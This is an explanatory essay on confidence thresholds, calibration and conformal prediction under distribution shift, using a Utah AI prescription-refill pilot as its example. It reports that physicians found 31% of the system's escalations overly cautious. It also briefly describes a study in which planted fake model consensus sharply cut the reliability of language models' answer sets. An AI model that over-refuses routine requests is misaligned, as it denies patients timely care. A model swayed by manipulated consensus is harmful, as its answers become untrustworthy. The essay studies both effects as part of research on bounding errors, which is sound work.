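# Do Abstention and Confidence Thresholds Hold When AI Systems Meet Novel, High-Stakes Queries?

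## Confidence thresholds, calibration and the kinds of shift

Many AI systems answer a query only when their confidence score reaches a set threshold. Otherwise they abstain, meaning they decline to answer or pass the query to a person or another system. For example, an AI medical assistant might answer a patient's question if its score is at least 90% and otherwise refer the patient to a clinician. Engineers began developing the theory of such rules in the 1950s for machines that recognise characters. Computer scientists now study them as selective prediction and classification with a reject option.

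Developers usually choose the cut-off, or threshold, on a calibration set, a collection of past queries with known answers, by checking how often the system was right at each level of the score. This gives them an error rate for queries like those in the set. That error rate doesn't establish whether the same threshold will keep mistakes rare when the queries are new and a mistake could have serious consequences, which is the question here.

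The medical case is being tested in Utah, where the company Doctronic runs a pilot in which an AI system handles requests to renew existing prescriptions. The system escalates uncertain cases to clinicians, according to Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The system escalated the other 28%, and physicians judged 31% of these escalations overly cautious. A co-founder said that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. The pilot is currently in its first phase, in which Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* requires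 a licensed practitioner, who can catch the system's mistakes, to authorize every request. In the second phase, the company will check only a 10% sample.

### The selective predictor

A selective predictor consists of a model that produces answers, a score s(x) for each query x, and a threshold t. The predictor answers when s(x) is at least t. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this description for an agent deciding whether to run a software tool and for a clinical model that either commits to a diagnosis or passes the case on.

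Two numbers describe how such a system performs. The answered share (called coverage in research papers) is the fraction of queries that clear the threshold. The selective error is the error rate among the answered queries. If 1,000 patients write in, and the assistant answers 700 and gets 35 of those wrong, the answered share is 70% and the selective error is 5%. Neither figure means much without the other, because the selective error leaves out the 300 unanswered queries, and a system can look extremely accurate by answering almost nothing.

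Even with both figures, someone has to decide what counts as an error. In Utah, the first physician did not agree with 9% of the recommendations. These led to requests for more information, which a second physician then reviewed. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it raises agreement from 91% to 97% and so lowers the selective error from 9% to 3%. Neither error rate measures what happened to the patients.

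For a language model the score usually comes from one of four places.

- **Token probability.** The model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each a probability, which software can combine into one number for the whole answer. *I-CALM* (2026), a study of abstention in language models, notes that the result depends on the rule for combining them and that an answer's wording and length can distort it.
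- **Stated percentage.** The prompt asks the model how likely its answer is to be right. This works even with commercial models that keep their token probabilities private.
- **Agreement between samples.** The system puts the same question to the model ten times, say, and counts how often the answers match. It costs ten runs instead of one.
- **A trained probe.** A small classifier reads the model's internal activations and predicts whether the answer will be right. It needs access to those internals, and its developers fit it on past questions, so it has the same dependence on old cases as the threshold.

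A threshold of 0.9 on one of these scores is a different rule from a threshold of 0.9 on another. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) compared confidence based on token probabilities with confidence that the model stated when shown its own answer. Each improved predictions of when a model would abstain, even after accounting for the other, but the stated confidence predicted accuracy less well.

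### Deriving the threshold from costs

Where should the threshold sit? Suppose that a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and abstaining scores 0. If the chance of being right is p, answering is worth p − (1 − p)c on average. That is above zero exactly when

p > c / (1 + c).

The threshold is 0.5 when c = 1, 0.75 when c = 3, 0.9 when c = 9 and 0.99 when c = 99. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to grading language models. Setting the medical assistant's threshold at 90% means judging that one wrong answer does as much harm as nine right ones do good.

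In the rule, p is the true chance of being right, but the system only has its confidence score. If the score is 0.9 and the true chance is 0.6, the expected value of answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3, so each such answer cancels, on average, the gain from three right ones. Abstaining would be better, but nothing in the system's output would show this.

Abstaining usually has a downside too, since it takes up a clinician's time and may leave a patient without medication for a few days. If abstaining loses d points, the threshold drops to (c − d)/(1 + c), which is 0.8 for c = 9 and d = 1. The physicians in Utah who called some escalations overly cautious were in effect arguing about how large d should be.

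The reject option goes back to C. K. Chow's 1957 paper on character recognition. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the optimal rejection rule and how errors fall as rejections rise. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) restated the rule in its modern form, which is to reject whenever the probability of the most likely class is below a threshold set by the relative costs of error and rejection. Chow also showed that the error rate of the optimal system can be calculated from its rejection rates alone. An operator could therefore calculate the error rate without checking any answers, but only if the probabilities are correct, which is in doubt.

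Many organisations would rather not assign a numerical penalty to a mistake. Instead, they cap the selective error and answer as many queries as possible, or fix the share of queries answered and minimise the error. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that these goals and Chow's all lead to the same kind of strategy, which is to answer a query when its expected loss is below a cut-off. The cut-off depends only on the penalties under Chow's rule, but it also depends on the mix of queries when the error is capped.

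This matters when the mix of queries changes. Suppose an assistant's scores are exactly right, and half of the queries in its calibration set score 0.98 and half score 0.84. If it answers them all, its selective error is 9%, under a ceiling of 10%. Later the harder queries grow to 80% of the traffic, and the selective error rises to 13.2%, over the ceiling, although every score is still correct. An operator with c = 4, and hence a threshold of 0.8, would still be right to answer both groups. So "the threshold no longer holds" can mean that the system exceeds its promised error rate or that it gives answers that do more harm than good on average, and either can happen without the other.

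### Calibration and ranking

Confidence scores are calibrated when answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Scores can be judged separately on ranking, which is how well they place right answers above wrong ones, regardless of their exact values.

Suppose a model gets six of ten questions right, with confidence scores from 0.96 to 0.99, and four wrong, with scores from 0.91 to 0.94. The scores rank the answers perfectly, because every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, but they are badly calibrated, because they average about 95% when only 60% of the answers are right. With a threshold of 0.9, the system answers all ten questions and, at c = 9, loses 30 points in total. Raising the threshold to 0.95, without changing the scores, makes the system give only the six right answers and gain 6 points.

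Heng and Soh (2025) state in *Know When to Abstain* that any change to the scores that preserves their order leaves the best possible selection unchanged. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) observes that applying Chow's rule requires knowing only whether the probability is above or below the threshold, not its exact value. For example, if the threshold is 0.9, giving a score of 0.95 to an answer with a 99% chance of being right doesn't change the decision.

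A second model might also get six of the ten right but give every answer a score of 0.6. It would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not rank right answers above wrong ones, so any threshold would make it answer all ten questions or none.

The standard measures of calibration can mislead here. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Expected calibration error groups answers into bins by stated probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, prefer the Brier score, partly because expected calibration error changes with the choice of bins. On the ten questions, the model that always reports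 0.6 has a Brier score of 0.24 and an expected calibration error of zero. The model with the perfect ranking has a Brier score of about 0.34. It does worse on both measures, but it is the only one of the two whose right answers a threshold can separate from its wrong ones.

Poor calibration is also the easier fault to repair. An operator who has fresh cases with known answers can re-estimate how scores relate to outcomes, which is called recalibration, or move the threshold. Neither step helps much if the scores rank cases in the wrong order. One threshold may also not be enough. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* finds that Chow's single cut-off stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class and tests the idea on remote-sensing images. All of these repairs require correct answers to recent queries, which nobody yet has for a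 truly new kind of query.

### Four kinds of shift

Shift is any difference between the queries used to set a threshold and the queries that arrive later. It takes several forms, which make a threshold less reliable in different ways.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the right answer to each input, or its probability, stays the same. Heng and Soh's example is a classifier trained on photographs of cats that then meets paintings of cats. For the medical assistant, the shift might come from a new contract with a maternity clinic, after which a third of the questions concern pregnancy but the correct advice on each is unchanged. If the scores are accurate for those questions too, only the overall error rate changes, as in the example with the 10% ceiling. The worse possibility is that the scores were always inaccurate for pregnancy questions, and the calibration set had too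 few of them for anyone to notice.

In label shift, the frequency of each class changes while the inputs within each class look the same. Suppose a certain description of symptoms is nine times as common among people with influenza as among people without it. In winter, when half of the people writing in have influenza, the answer "influenza" to that description is right 90% of the time. In summer, when only a tenth have it, the same answer is right half the time. A system that still gives the answer a score of 0.9 will keep answering, and each answer is now worth 0.5 − 0.5 × 9 = −4 on average.

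Outcome shift means that the same input now has a different right answer, or a different chance of being answered correctly. For example, a regulator lowers the maximum dose of a drug, but the assistant keeps giving the old figure with the same confidence. Label shift overlaps with outcome shift because it also changes the chance of being right on a given input. Under label shift, however, the new class frequencies explain the whole change, so an operator who knows them can correct for it. This correction does not work when the facts themselves have changed.

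In a score shift, the same model gives the same question a different confidence score because its settings or context changed. If an engineer raises the sampling temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, the number of samples that agree may drop from nine in ten to six in ten, and the assistant starts to refer patients whom it used to answer. An added instruction to sound reassuring could raise the percentages the model states. *I-CALM* tests for a similar problem by checking whether stated confidence stays stable when the prompt is reworded.

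### What makes a query novel or high-stakes

For the purposes of a threshold, a query is novel when the calibration set holds few or no similar cases. Even more than a hundred can be too few. Priye and colleagues calculate that if a system's true selective error is 5%, it takes 179 answered cases to have an 80% chance of certifying, with 95% confidence, that the error is no more than 10%. Collecting that many cases of a rare condition may take many years.

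Novelty relative to the model's training data is different, although the two often occur together. Kalai and colleagues show that, in a simplified setting, a model that has had only its initial training will invent at least roughly the share of facts that appeared exactly once in its training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, it should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. It makes few errors on country capitals, which appear many times. A novel question can also look ordinary. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier paper on the same argument, suggests that the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier may be unlikely in training data and may lead some models to answer incorrectly.

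For high-stakes queries, the penalty c for a wrong answer is large. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less damage than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. A large c also leaves less room for miscalibration. If the confidence score is 0.99 but the true probability of being correct is 0.95, the expected score for answering is 0.9 points when c = 1 and −4 points when c = 99.

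Novelty and high stakes can occur separately. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, a novel question with low stakes, and got three different wrong answers. A question about the dose of a common heart drug is routine but dangerous to get wrong. The two often coincide, though, partly because careful operators start with common, low-risk queries, which then make up the calibration set. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) limits the pilot to a fixed list of medications, 191 by Fierce Healthcare's count. Doctronic left out all injectable drugs for safety. It hopes to add some, including diabetes medications, once the system has proved safe, but the evidence of safety would come from a record that contains no injectables.

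## What an error guarantee assumes and how shift breaks it

A long enough record of past cases lets an operator issue a certificate, which states, at a chosen level of confidence, that the selective error is no higher than some limit. The statistical method dates from 1934 and is exact, but it relies on an assumption about future queries that novel queries are the most likely to violate.

### Certifying a threshold

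Suppose that the medical assistant's operator has settled on a threshold and will accept a selective error of at most 10%. Clinicians check n answers that cleared the threshold and find E errors. If the true error rate were u, the chance of finding E errors or fewer would be

Σ C(n, j) uʲ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0, 1, …, E,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers out of n. This chance falls as u rises, so it equals 5% at exactly one value of u (unless every answer was wrong). Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson proposed that value as an upper limit for the error rate. A system with a higher error rate would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The operator certifies the threshold if the limit comes out at 10% or below.

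When the clinicians find no errors, the sum reduces to (1 − u)ⁿ. Since 0.9²⁸ is about 0.052 and 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047, the guarantee requires at least 29 answers without an error. A single error raises the requirement to 46 answers. A limit of 1%, which would suit higher stakes better, requires 299 answers without an error.

A system with a true error rate of 5%, half the limit, has a 0.95²⁹, or about 23%, chance of giving 29 right answers in a row, so even a good system will often fail a test this short. This is why Priye and colleagues require 179 cases for an 80% chance of certification. With 179 answers, the operator can tolerate up to 11 errors, and a system with a 5% error rate makes about nine on average.

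The operator may also want a separate certificate for each drug, because an assistant that is safe on average could still be unsafe for one of them. For fifty certificates to hold together at 95% confidence, the standard correction allows each one only a 0.1% chance of being false. Priye and colleagues calculate that each drug then needs 450 answered cases, or 22,500 for all fifty. With five hundred drugs, the figure rises only to 600 each. The number of cases depends far more on how close the system's true error is to the limit. If that error is 9% instead of 5%, each of the fifty drugs needs 13,407 cases, or more than 670,000 in total, so a system can meet its limit and still have no realistic prospect of proving it.

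The guarantee assumes that the operator chose the threshold before looking at the cases. Trying many thresholds on the same cases makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) solves this problem for image classifiers. Its algorithm sorts the cases by confidence score and searches for a threshold by repeated halving, which takes 13 steps for 5,000 cases. It divides the permitted chance of a false certificate among the steps.

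They tested the algorithm on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that got about 6.5% of images wrong when it answered every time. For an error limit of 1% at 99.9% confidence, the algorithm found a threshold at which the network answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. They tried six limits, from 1% to 6%, and the test error stayed below the limit each time.

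The test and calibration images, though, came from a random split of the same collection. The binomial formula assumes that the checked answers are independent draws with the same chance of error, and the certificate extends to later answers only if they come from the same source. The 95% confidence covers bad luck in drawing the calibration cases, but not later changes in the queries. Among operators whose systems exceed the limit, no more than one in twenty would draw a sample good enough to pass.

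### Split conformal prediction and the line that needs exchangeability

Conformal prediction derives its guarantee differently, and its proof shows exactly where it relies on the assumption. The method returns a set of candidate answers built to contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. A system can then answer when the set holds a single candidate and abstain otherwise. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes the most widely used version, split conformal prediction, which has four steps.

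1. Train the model and then leave it alone. Choose a measure of how badly a candidate answer fits a query, such as one minus the probability that the model gives it. Call this the misfit. Unlike a confidence score, it is better when it is low.
2. Take n fresh queries with known answers, say 99, and compute the misfit of the right answer to each.
3. Sort these misfits from lowest to highest and pick the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the permitted rate of misses. For 99 queries and α = 0.1, that is the 90th. Call its value q.
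4. For a new query, return every candidate whose misfit is at most q. If q is 0.7, the set holds every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.3.

The proof that these sets contain the right answer at least 90% of the time takes three lines.

1. The set contains the right answer exactly when that answer's misfit is among the 90 lowest of the 100 misfits, counting the 99 old ones and the new one.
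2. The 100 misfits are exchangeable, so (leaving ties aside) the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100.
3. The chance that its rank is 90 or lower is therefore 90 in 100.

Only the second line assumes anything about the data. Values are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same when someone reorders them, as it does for independent draws from one source. If the 100 misfits are exchangeable and someone shuffles them, nobody can do better than guess which one belongs to the new query. The proof works for a small calibration set, any data distribution and even a bad model, though a bad model produces larger sets. But if the second line fails, the proof no longer guarantees the 90% rate. When the right answers to unfamiliar queries tend to fit badly, their misfits are more likely to land in ranks 91 to 100, and set coverage drops.

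Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the effect in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, using records of electricity prices and demand in two Australian states from 1996 to 1999. They used a standard conformal method to predict how much electricity passed between the states. Because the answer was a number, the method returned intervals instead of sets, and these were meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. They contained it 85.2% of the time when the records were in their original order, and 89.9% when the researchers shuffled the records, which makes them exchangeable. Most of the loss came from a long stretch in the middle of the period, when the transfers were harder to predict. In a second test, the researchers built intervals from US counties in the Eastern time zone and applied them to counties elsewhere, where they contained the change in the Democratic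 presidential vote in only 74.3% of cases.

Most evaluations also shuffle, dividing one dataset at random into calibration and test cases. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared random splits with realistic separations on seven engineering datasets. One task was to predict the strength of concrete older than any specimen in the training data. The target was 95% coverage. On random splits, the conformal methods reached at least 94.6% on every dataset. Under the hardest shifts, the 11 methods that always give an interval (some conformal, some not) averaged between 40% and 75%. A good result on a random split therefore does little more than confirm the theorem, and it gives little information about how the method will perform on new kinds of cases.

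The second line can fail even when the queries stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only the models' temperature and numerical precision. Operators often lower precision to save memory. This is a score shift, because the old misfits come from one setting and the new misfit from another. On difficult multiple-choice questions, eight small language models averaged 90.2% set coverage when calibration and use had the same settings. With mismatched settings, the average was 63.9%, and 50.8% in the worst case. The effect varied a good deal between models and datasets, and some mismatches made the sets too cautious instead.

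### A change in the mix of queries

The binomial certificate fails in a similar way. Suppose the medical assistant receives ordinary and unusual queries. It answers 80% of the ordinary ones, getting 4% of those answers wrong, and 30% of the unusual ones, getting 60% of those answers wrong. Unusual queries then grow from 5% to 30% of the traffic, perhaps because a specialist clinic has signed up, while the assistant's answer and error rates for each kind stay the same.

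| Per 10,000 queries | Old mix | New mix |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries received | 9,500 | 7,000 |
| Ordinary queries answered (wrong) | 7,600 (304) | 5,600 (224) |
| Unusual queries received | 500 | 3,000 |
| Unusual queries answered (wrong) | 150 (90) | 900 (540) |
| Answered share | 77.5% | 65% |
| Selective error | 5.1% | 11.8% |

The selective error more than doubles. An operator who found 394 errors among 7,750 answers under the old mix could certify, at 95% confidence, that the error rate was no higher than about 5.5%, well below a 10% limit. That certificate was correct for the old mix, and a larger calibration set would only have estimated the old rate more precisely. With these figures, the error rate exceeds 10% once unusual queries make up about 24% of the traffic.

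The threshold stops only 70% of the unusual queries, and most of the answers that get through are wrong. The visible signs of this problem are weak. Abstentions rise from 2,250 to 3,500, so the system appears, and in a sense is, more careful.

This is the more harmful kind of covariate shift, in which the scores were misleading for unusual queries from the start. If the scores had been calibrated within each kind of query, a threshold of 0.9 would have kept the error rate at or below 10% for each kind, and therefore for any mixture of the two. The calibration set did contain evidence of the problem, since 90 of its 150 answers to unusual queries were wrong. But those 150 answers were less than 2% of the total, so they barely changed the average error rate that the operator was certifying.

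### How far the error can rise

There is a general bound on the damage. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap at all. Apply it to the answered queries, together with their right answers, before and after the change. A wrong answer is one such event, so its probability cannot change by more than the distance:

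new selective error ≤ old selective error + total variation distance.

In the example, unusual queries rise from 1.9% to 13.8% of all answers, which gives a distance of 0.119. The bound therefore allows an error of up to 17.0%. The actual error is lower, at 11.8%, because some of the additional answers to unusual queries are right and some of the ordinary answers they replace were wrong.

The same reasoning applies to conformal prediction. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) shows that set coverage cannot fall by more than the total variation distance between the old and new data. Barber and colleagues prove a version in which every calibration case may come from a different distribution. They also show that the loss depends on the distance between the misfit scores, which can be much smaller than the distance between the raw data. If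 patients start to write longer messages but the misfit scores behave as before, the guarantee does not weaken.

The bound has a drawback for high-stakes use because it adds the distance to the error rate. A distance of 0.05 might raise the error rate from 20% to 25%, which many operators could accept, but it might also raise it from 1% to 6%, which means six times as many mistakes.

A worse difficulty is that the distance cannot be estimated in practice because it depends on the right answers to the new queries, as Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*. Suppose that 8% of the assistant's answers concern the maximum dose of one drug, and that all of them are right until the regulator changes that dose. The selective error then rises by eight percentage points, but the messages, answers and scores stay the same, so the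 operator cannot detect the rise from them.

Even the part of the distance that concerns only the queries is hard to measure. Two samples of patients' messages will share almost no identical messages, so comparing them directly gives a distance close to 1 even if nothing has changed. Correia and Louizos avoid this problem by using optimal transport, which measures how far one collection of scores would have to move to match another. Their first bounds require correct answers for the new cases. They also derive one that doesn't, but it can be loose. Corrections such as reweighting the calibration cases need further assumptions about the kind of shift.

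For a completely new kind of query, the distance may be 1, and the bound then permits any error rate. Barber and colleagues state that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee set coverage for a case from a distribution that bears no resemblance to the earlier data. A threshold may well work on such queries, but showing that it does requires evidence other than the certificate.

### Guarantees on average and for each group

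Even without shift, a limit on selective error constrains only the average across all the answers the assistant gives. Suppose the limit is 5% and 1% of those answers are high-stakes. Out of 10,000 answers, up to 500 may be wrong. The assistant could get all 100 high-stakes answers wrong and still meet the limit, as long as it made no more than 400 errors in the other 9,900.

Suppose a right answer gains 1 point, as before, and a wrong one loses 1 point on an ordinary query and 99 on a high-stakes one. With the errors distributed as above, the ordinary answers gain 9,100 points and the high-stakes answers lose 9,900, a net loss of 800, so patients would be better off without the assistant. If the same 500 errors occurred at the same rate on both kinds of query, the certificate would be the same, but the assistant would gain 8,510 points.

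Conformal sets have the same gap, because 90% coverage does not guarantee a selective error of at most 10%. Suppose that sets contain the right answer 90% of the time, and that the system answers only when a set holds a single candidate, which happens 30% of the time. The 10% of sets that miss the right answer could all be single-candidate sets, in which case a third of the system's answers would be wrong.

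In experiments, averages have concealed failures of this sort. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated a system of four language models on multiple-choice questions. They then showed the models the same questions along with a made-up conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer. Average set coverage fell from 90% to 76%. Among the tenth of questions on which the system's confidence had been just high enough for the set to include the right answer, coverage fell from 87% to 47%. Another test targeted only the 10% of questions on which the system was least confident. Coverage on those fell from 92% to 52%, but overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86%, a change an operator could easily overlook.

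A guarantee for each individual query would be better. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain how this differs from an overall guarantee with the example of a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25. Earlier researchers had proved that when patients' characteristics vary continuously, a method that gives the 95% guarantee to every individual, for every possible distribution of the data, must return ranges that are infinitely wide on average, which makes them useless. This is because, without further assumptions, outcomes could always behave differently for exactly the patient in question.

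Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee, which limits the error to α within every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to keep the overall error at or below α × δ. Even if all the errors fell within one such group, its error would be at most α. With this method, a 5% limit in every group that makes up at least 1% of the population requires an overall error of 0.05% or less. Their main theorem shows that no method can give essentially narrower intervals than this one. For an assistant that abstains, the counterpart of very wide intervals would presumably be answering very few questions.

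Operators can avoid this problem by naming the groups beforehand and calibrating separately for each, such as men under 25 and men from 25 to 35. Barber and colleagues show that useful guarantees are possible if the collection of groups is simple enough for the amount of data. With the binomial certificate, certifying an overall error limit of 0.05% at 95% confidence takes 5,990 answers without an error, while certifying a 5% limit for high-stakes answers alone takes 59. If high-stakes answers are 1% of the traffic, collecting 59 of them takes about 5,900 answers, so the wait is nearly as long. But the assistant no longer has to answer every ordinary query correctly, and the operator can shorten the wait by seeking out high-stakes cases to check.

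Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that a guarantee for every possible input would also hold under any covariate shift. If the error is at most 5% for each kind of query, no change in the mix can push the average above 5%. Conversely, a guarantee that holds under every covariate shift must hold for each kind of query, because a shift can concentrate all the traffic on one kind. The impossibility result for individuals therefore also rules out a useful method that works under every covariate shift.

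Certifying each group of queries separately gives partial protection, because the certificates then hold even if the mix of groups changes, as long as the queries within each group stay the same. In the earlier example, an operator who had certified unusual queries separately would have seen their 60% error rate and could have raised the threshold for them or stopped answering them. But someone must first have recognised the group and collected enough cases from it. Doctronic could exclude injectable drugs, but it cannot exclude a kind of request that nobody has thought of yet.

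## What can still be guaranteed when the inputs change

An operator who knows something about how the queries have changed can often correct a guarantee that was based on the old queries. An operator who doesn't can still limit mistakes, either by having the system abstain more or by adjusting the threshold as the correct answers become known. Researchers have proved guarantees for all of these approaches, but each requires additional assumptions, data or abstentions.

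### Reweighting past cases

Under covariate shift, the old cases still show how often the system is right on each kind of query. They are just in the wrong proportions. To correct the proportions, the operator gives each old case a weight:

w(x) = density of x among new queries / density of x among old queries.

A kind of query that has become six times as common then counts six times. The estimated selective error on the new queries is

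(sum of w(x) over the wrong answers) / (sum of w(x) over all the answers),

where both sums run over the old answers that someone has checked.

In the earlier example, unusual queries grew from 5% to 30% of the medical assistant's traffic. Each unusual query gets a weight of 30/5 = 6, and each ordinary one gets 70/95, or about 0.74. With these weights, the 394 errors and 7,750 answers in the old record count as 764 and 6,500, so the estimated error rate is 11.8%. This matches the actual rate after the change, and the operator didn't have to check any new answers to get it. The operator can now raise the threshold until the weighted estimate is back under the limit.

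In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) applied the same weights to conformal sets. Their method adds up the weights of the sorted misfits until they reach 90% of the total, instead of taking the 90th of 99 misfits. The total includes the weight of the new query, whose misfit the method treats as infinite. If the weights are correct, the sets contain the right answer at least 90% of the time.

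They tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by NASA airfoils, predicting the sound level from five variables. To create a shift, they resampled the test cases so that some conditions became more common. With a 90% target, ordinary intervals contained the true value 82.2% of the time on average, and weighted intervals 90.8%. In practice nobody knows the true weights, so the researchers also estimated them by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. An input's weight is proportional to p/(1 − p), where p is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the input is new. This method requires a collection of new queries but not their answers. Intervals using the estimated weights contained the true value 91.0% of the time on average.

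The test was favourable because it had only five variables and the new cases came from the same dataset, so the right answer for a given input could not have changed. Even so, one type of classifier sometimes assigned a probability of 1 to an input being new, which makes the weight infinite, and the researchers had to cap its probabilities at 0.99.

### How much the weights cost

Unequal weights make a calibration set less informative. A common rule of thumb for the loss is the effective sample size,

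(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights),

which equals the number of cases when all the weights are the same. Suppose that clinicians have checked 100 of the assistant's answers, only two of which concern pregnancy, and that after the contract with the maternity clinic half of the answers do. The two pregnancy cases get a weight of 0.5/0.02 = 25 each, and the other 98 get about 0.51 each. The weights add up to 100 and their squares to about 1,276, so the effective sample size is about 7.8. If the assistant got the other 98 right, the estimated error is 0%, 25% or 50%, depending on whether it got none, one or both of the pregnancy cases wrong. An operator who relied on the unweighted count would think that 100 cases supported the estimate, when half of it rests on two.

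In the airfoil test, coverage varied more across random splits when Tibshirani and colleagues used weights. It varied by almost the same amount when they ran the ordinary method with the calibration set cut to the effective sample size, so the smaller effective sample size accounted for the extra variation.

Formal guarantees can require much more calibration data than the rule of thumb suggests. In *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), the margin for error grows in proportion to the largest weight, even if very few cases have that weight. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the weight is about 21 in one small region and 0.99 everywhere else. Those weights imply that the region holds roughly 0.05% of the old queries and 1% of the new ones. The effective sample size falls by only about a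 sixth, but a guarantee that scales with the largest weight is as loose as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller.

*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows that estimated weights can give less variable results than the true ones when the estimate uses the calibration inputs. This is probably because such an estimate also corrects for chance imbalances in the sample, such as a calibration set with three pregnancy cases instead of the expected two. But with estimated weights, a guarantee for selective error depends on how accurate the weights are, and *Certify or Refuse* (2026) points out that an earlier method simply assumes a level of accuracy.

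Reweighting can't help with a query unlike any past case, because the density in the denominator is zero and there is no old case to weight. With conformal sets, the new query's own weight provides some protection. If 99 calibration cases have a total weight of 99 and the target is 90%, a new query with a weight above 11 makes up more than a tenth of the total. The set then includes every possible answer, so the system would abstain. The weighted estimate of selective error has no such protection. If a tenth of the new traffic is of a kind that never appeared before, the estimate describes only the other nine tenths, and nothing in the calculation shows that the rest is missing.

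Lin and colleagues consider it infeasible to estimate these densities from the text of language model prompts because there are so many possible prompts. They also warn that very uneven weights can make every set include all the answers, which is valid but useless. Their method instead compares numerical summaries of the prompts' meaning.

The estimation is much easier if only the mix of known groups has changed. Tibshirani and colleagues describe a hospital that wants to use another hospital's data to produce prediction intervals for its own patients, but will not share a sensitive attribute of each patient, such as sex. If patients of each sex are alike at the two hospitals, the overall proportion of women is enough to calculate the weights. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, use a classifier to estimate each group's share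 of the new traffic. They prove that set coverage holds if the classifier gets these shares right on average, even if it misjudges individual queries. The new traffic must still come entirely from groups in the calibration set.

### Correcting for label shift

Under label shift, the weight of a case is the new frequency of its class divided by its old frequency. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, show how to work out the new frequencies from the system's own predictions.

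In the earlier influenza example, half of the people writing in had influenza in winter. Suppose that the assistant predicted it for 90% of those who had it and 10% of those who did not, and that in summer it predicts influenza for 18% of people. If q is the share who really have it, then

0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.18,

which gives q = 0.1. The odds of influenza before anyone reads the symptoms have fallen from 1:1 to 1:9. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9:1, so dividing by nine gives even odds and a corrected score of 0.5. The assistant now abstains, and no clinician had to diagnose a summer patient. With more classes there are more equations, but the method is the same.

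Besides label shift, the method assumes that every class among the new queries appeared among the old ones, and that the predictions separate the classes well enough for the equations to have a single solution. Poor separation magnifies errors. In the example, mismeasuring the 18% by one percentage point shifts the estimate of q by 1.25 points, but it would shift the estimate by ten points if the assistant predicted influenza for 55% of those who had it and 45% of those who didn't. The operator can estimate the frequencies even if the model isn't calibrated, but correcting the scores this way works only if they were calibrated to begin with.

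Lipton and colleagues motivate their work with a pneumonia detector that flags 0.1% of patients for months and then, one January, flags 5%. If ordinary pneumonia has spread, their equations give its new frequency. If the cause is a new disease that looks similar on an X-ray, the equations still produce a frequency, but the wrong one, because the detector has no separate class for the new disease.

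### Abstaining wherever past cases leave the answer open

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives a guarantee that holds even when old and new queries do not overlap. Its framework is called PQ learning, where P is the old distribution of queries and Q is the new one. Q can be anything, including a set of queries an adversary picked to cause errors.

No threshold fixed in advance can have such a guarantee. If the system would answer even one query wrongly, the new traffic could consist entirely of that query. The system therefore has to look at a batch of new queries, without their correct answers, before deciding which to answer.

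1. Fit a classifier to the old cases, whose answers are known.
2. Search the same family of classifiers for a rival that matches the first on every old case but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the new queries, counting only those the system would still answer.
3. If there is a rival, abstain wherever the two disagree and search again. If there is none, answer everything that remains.

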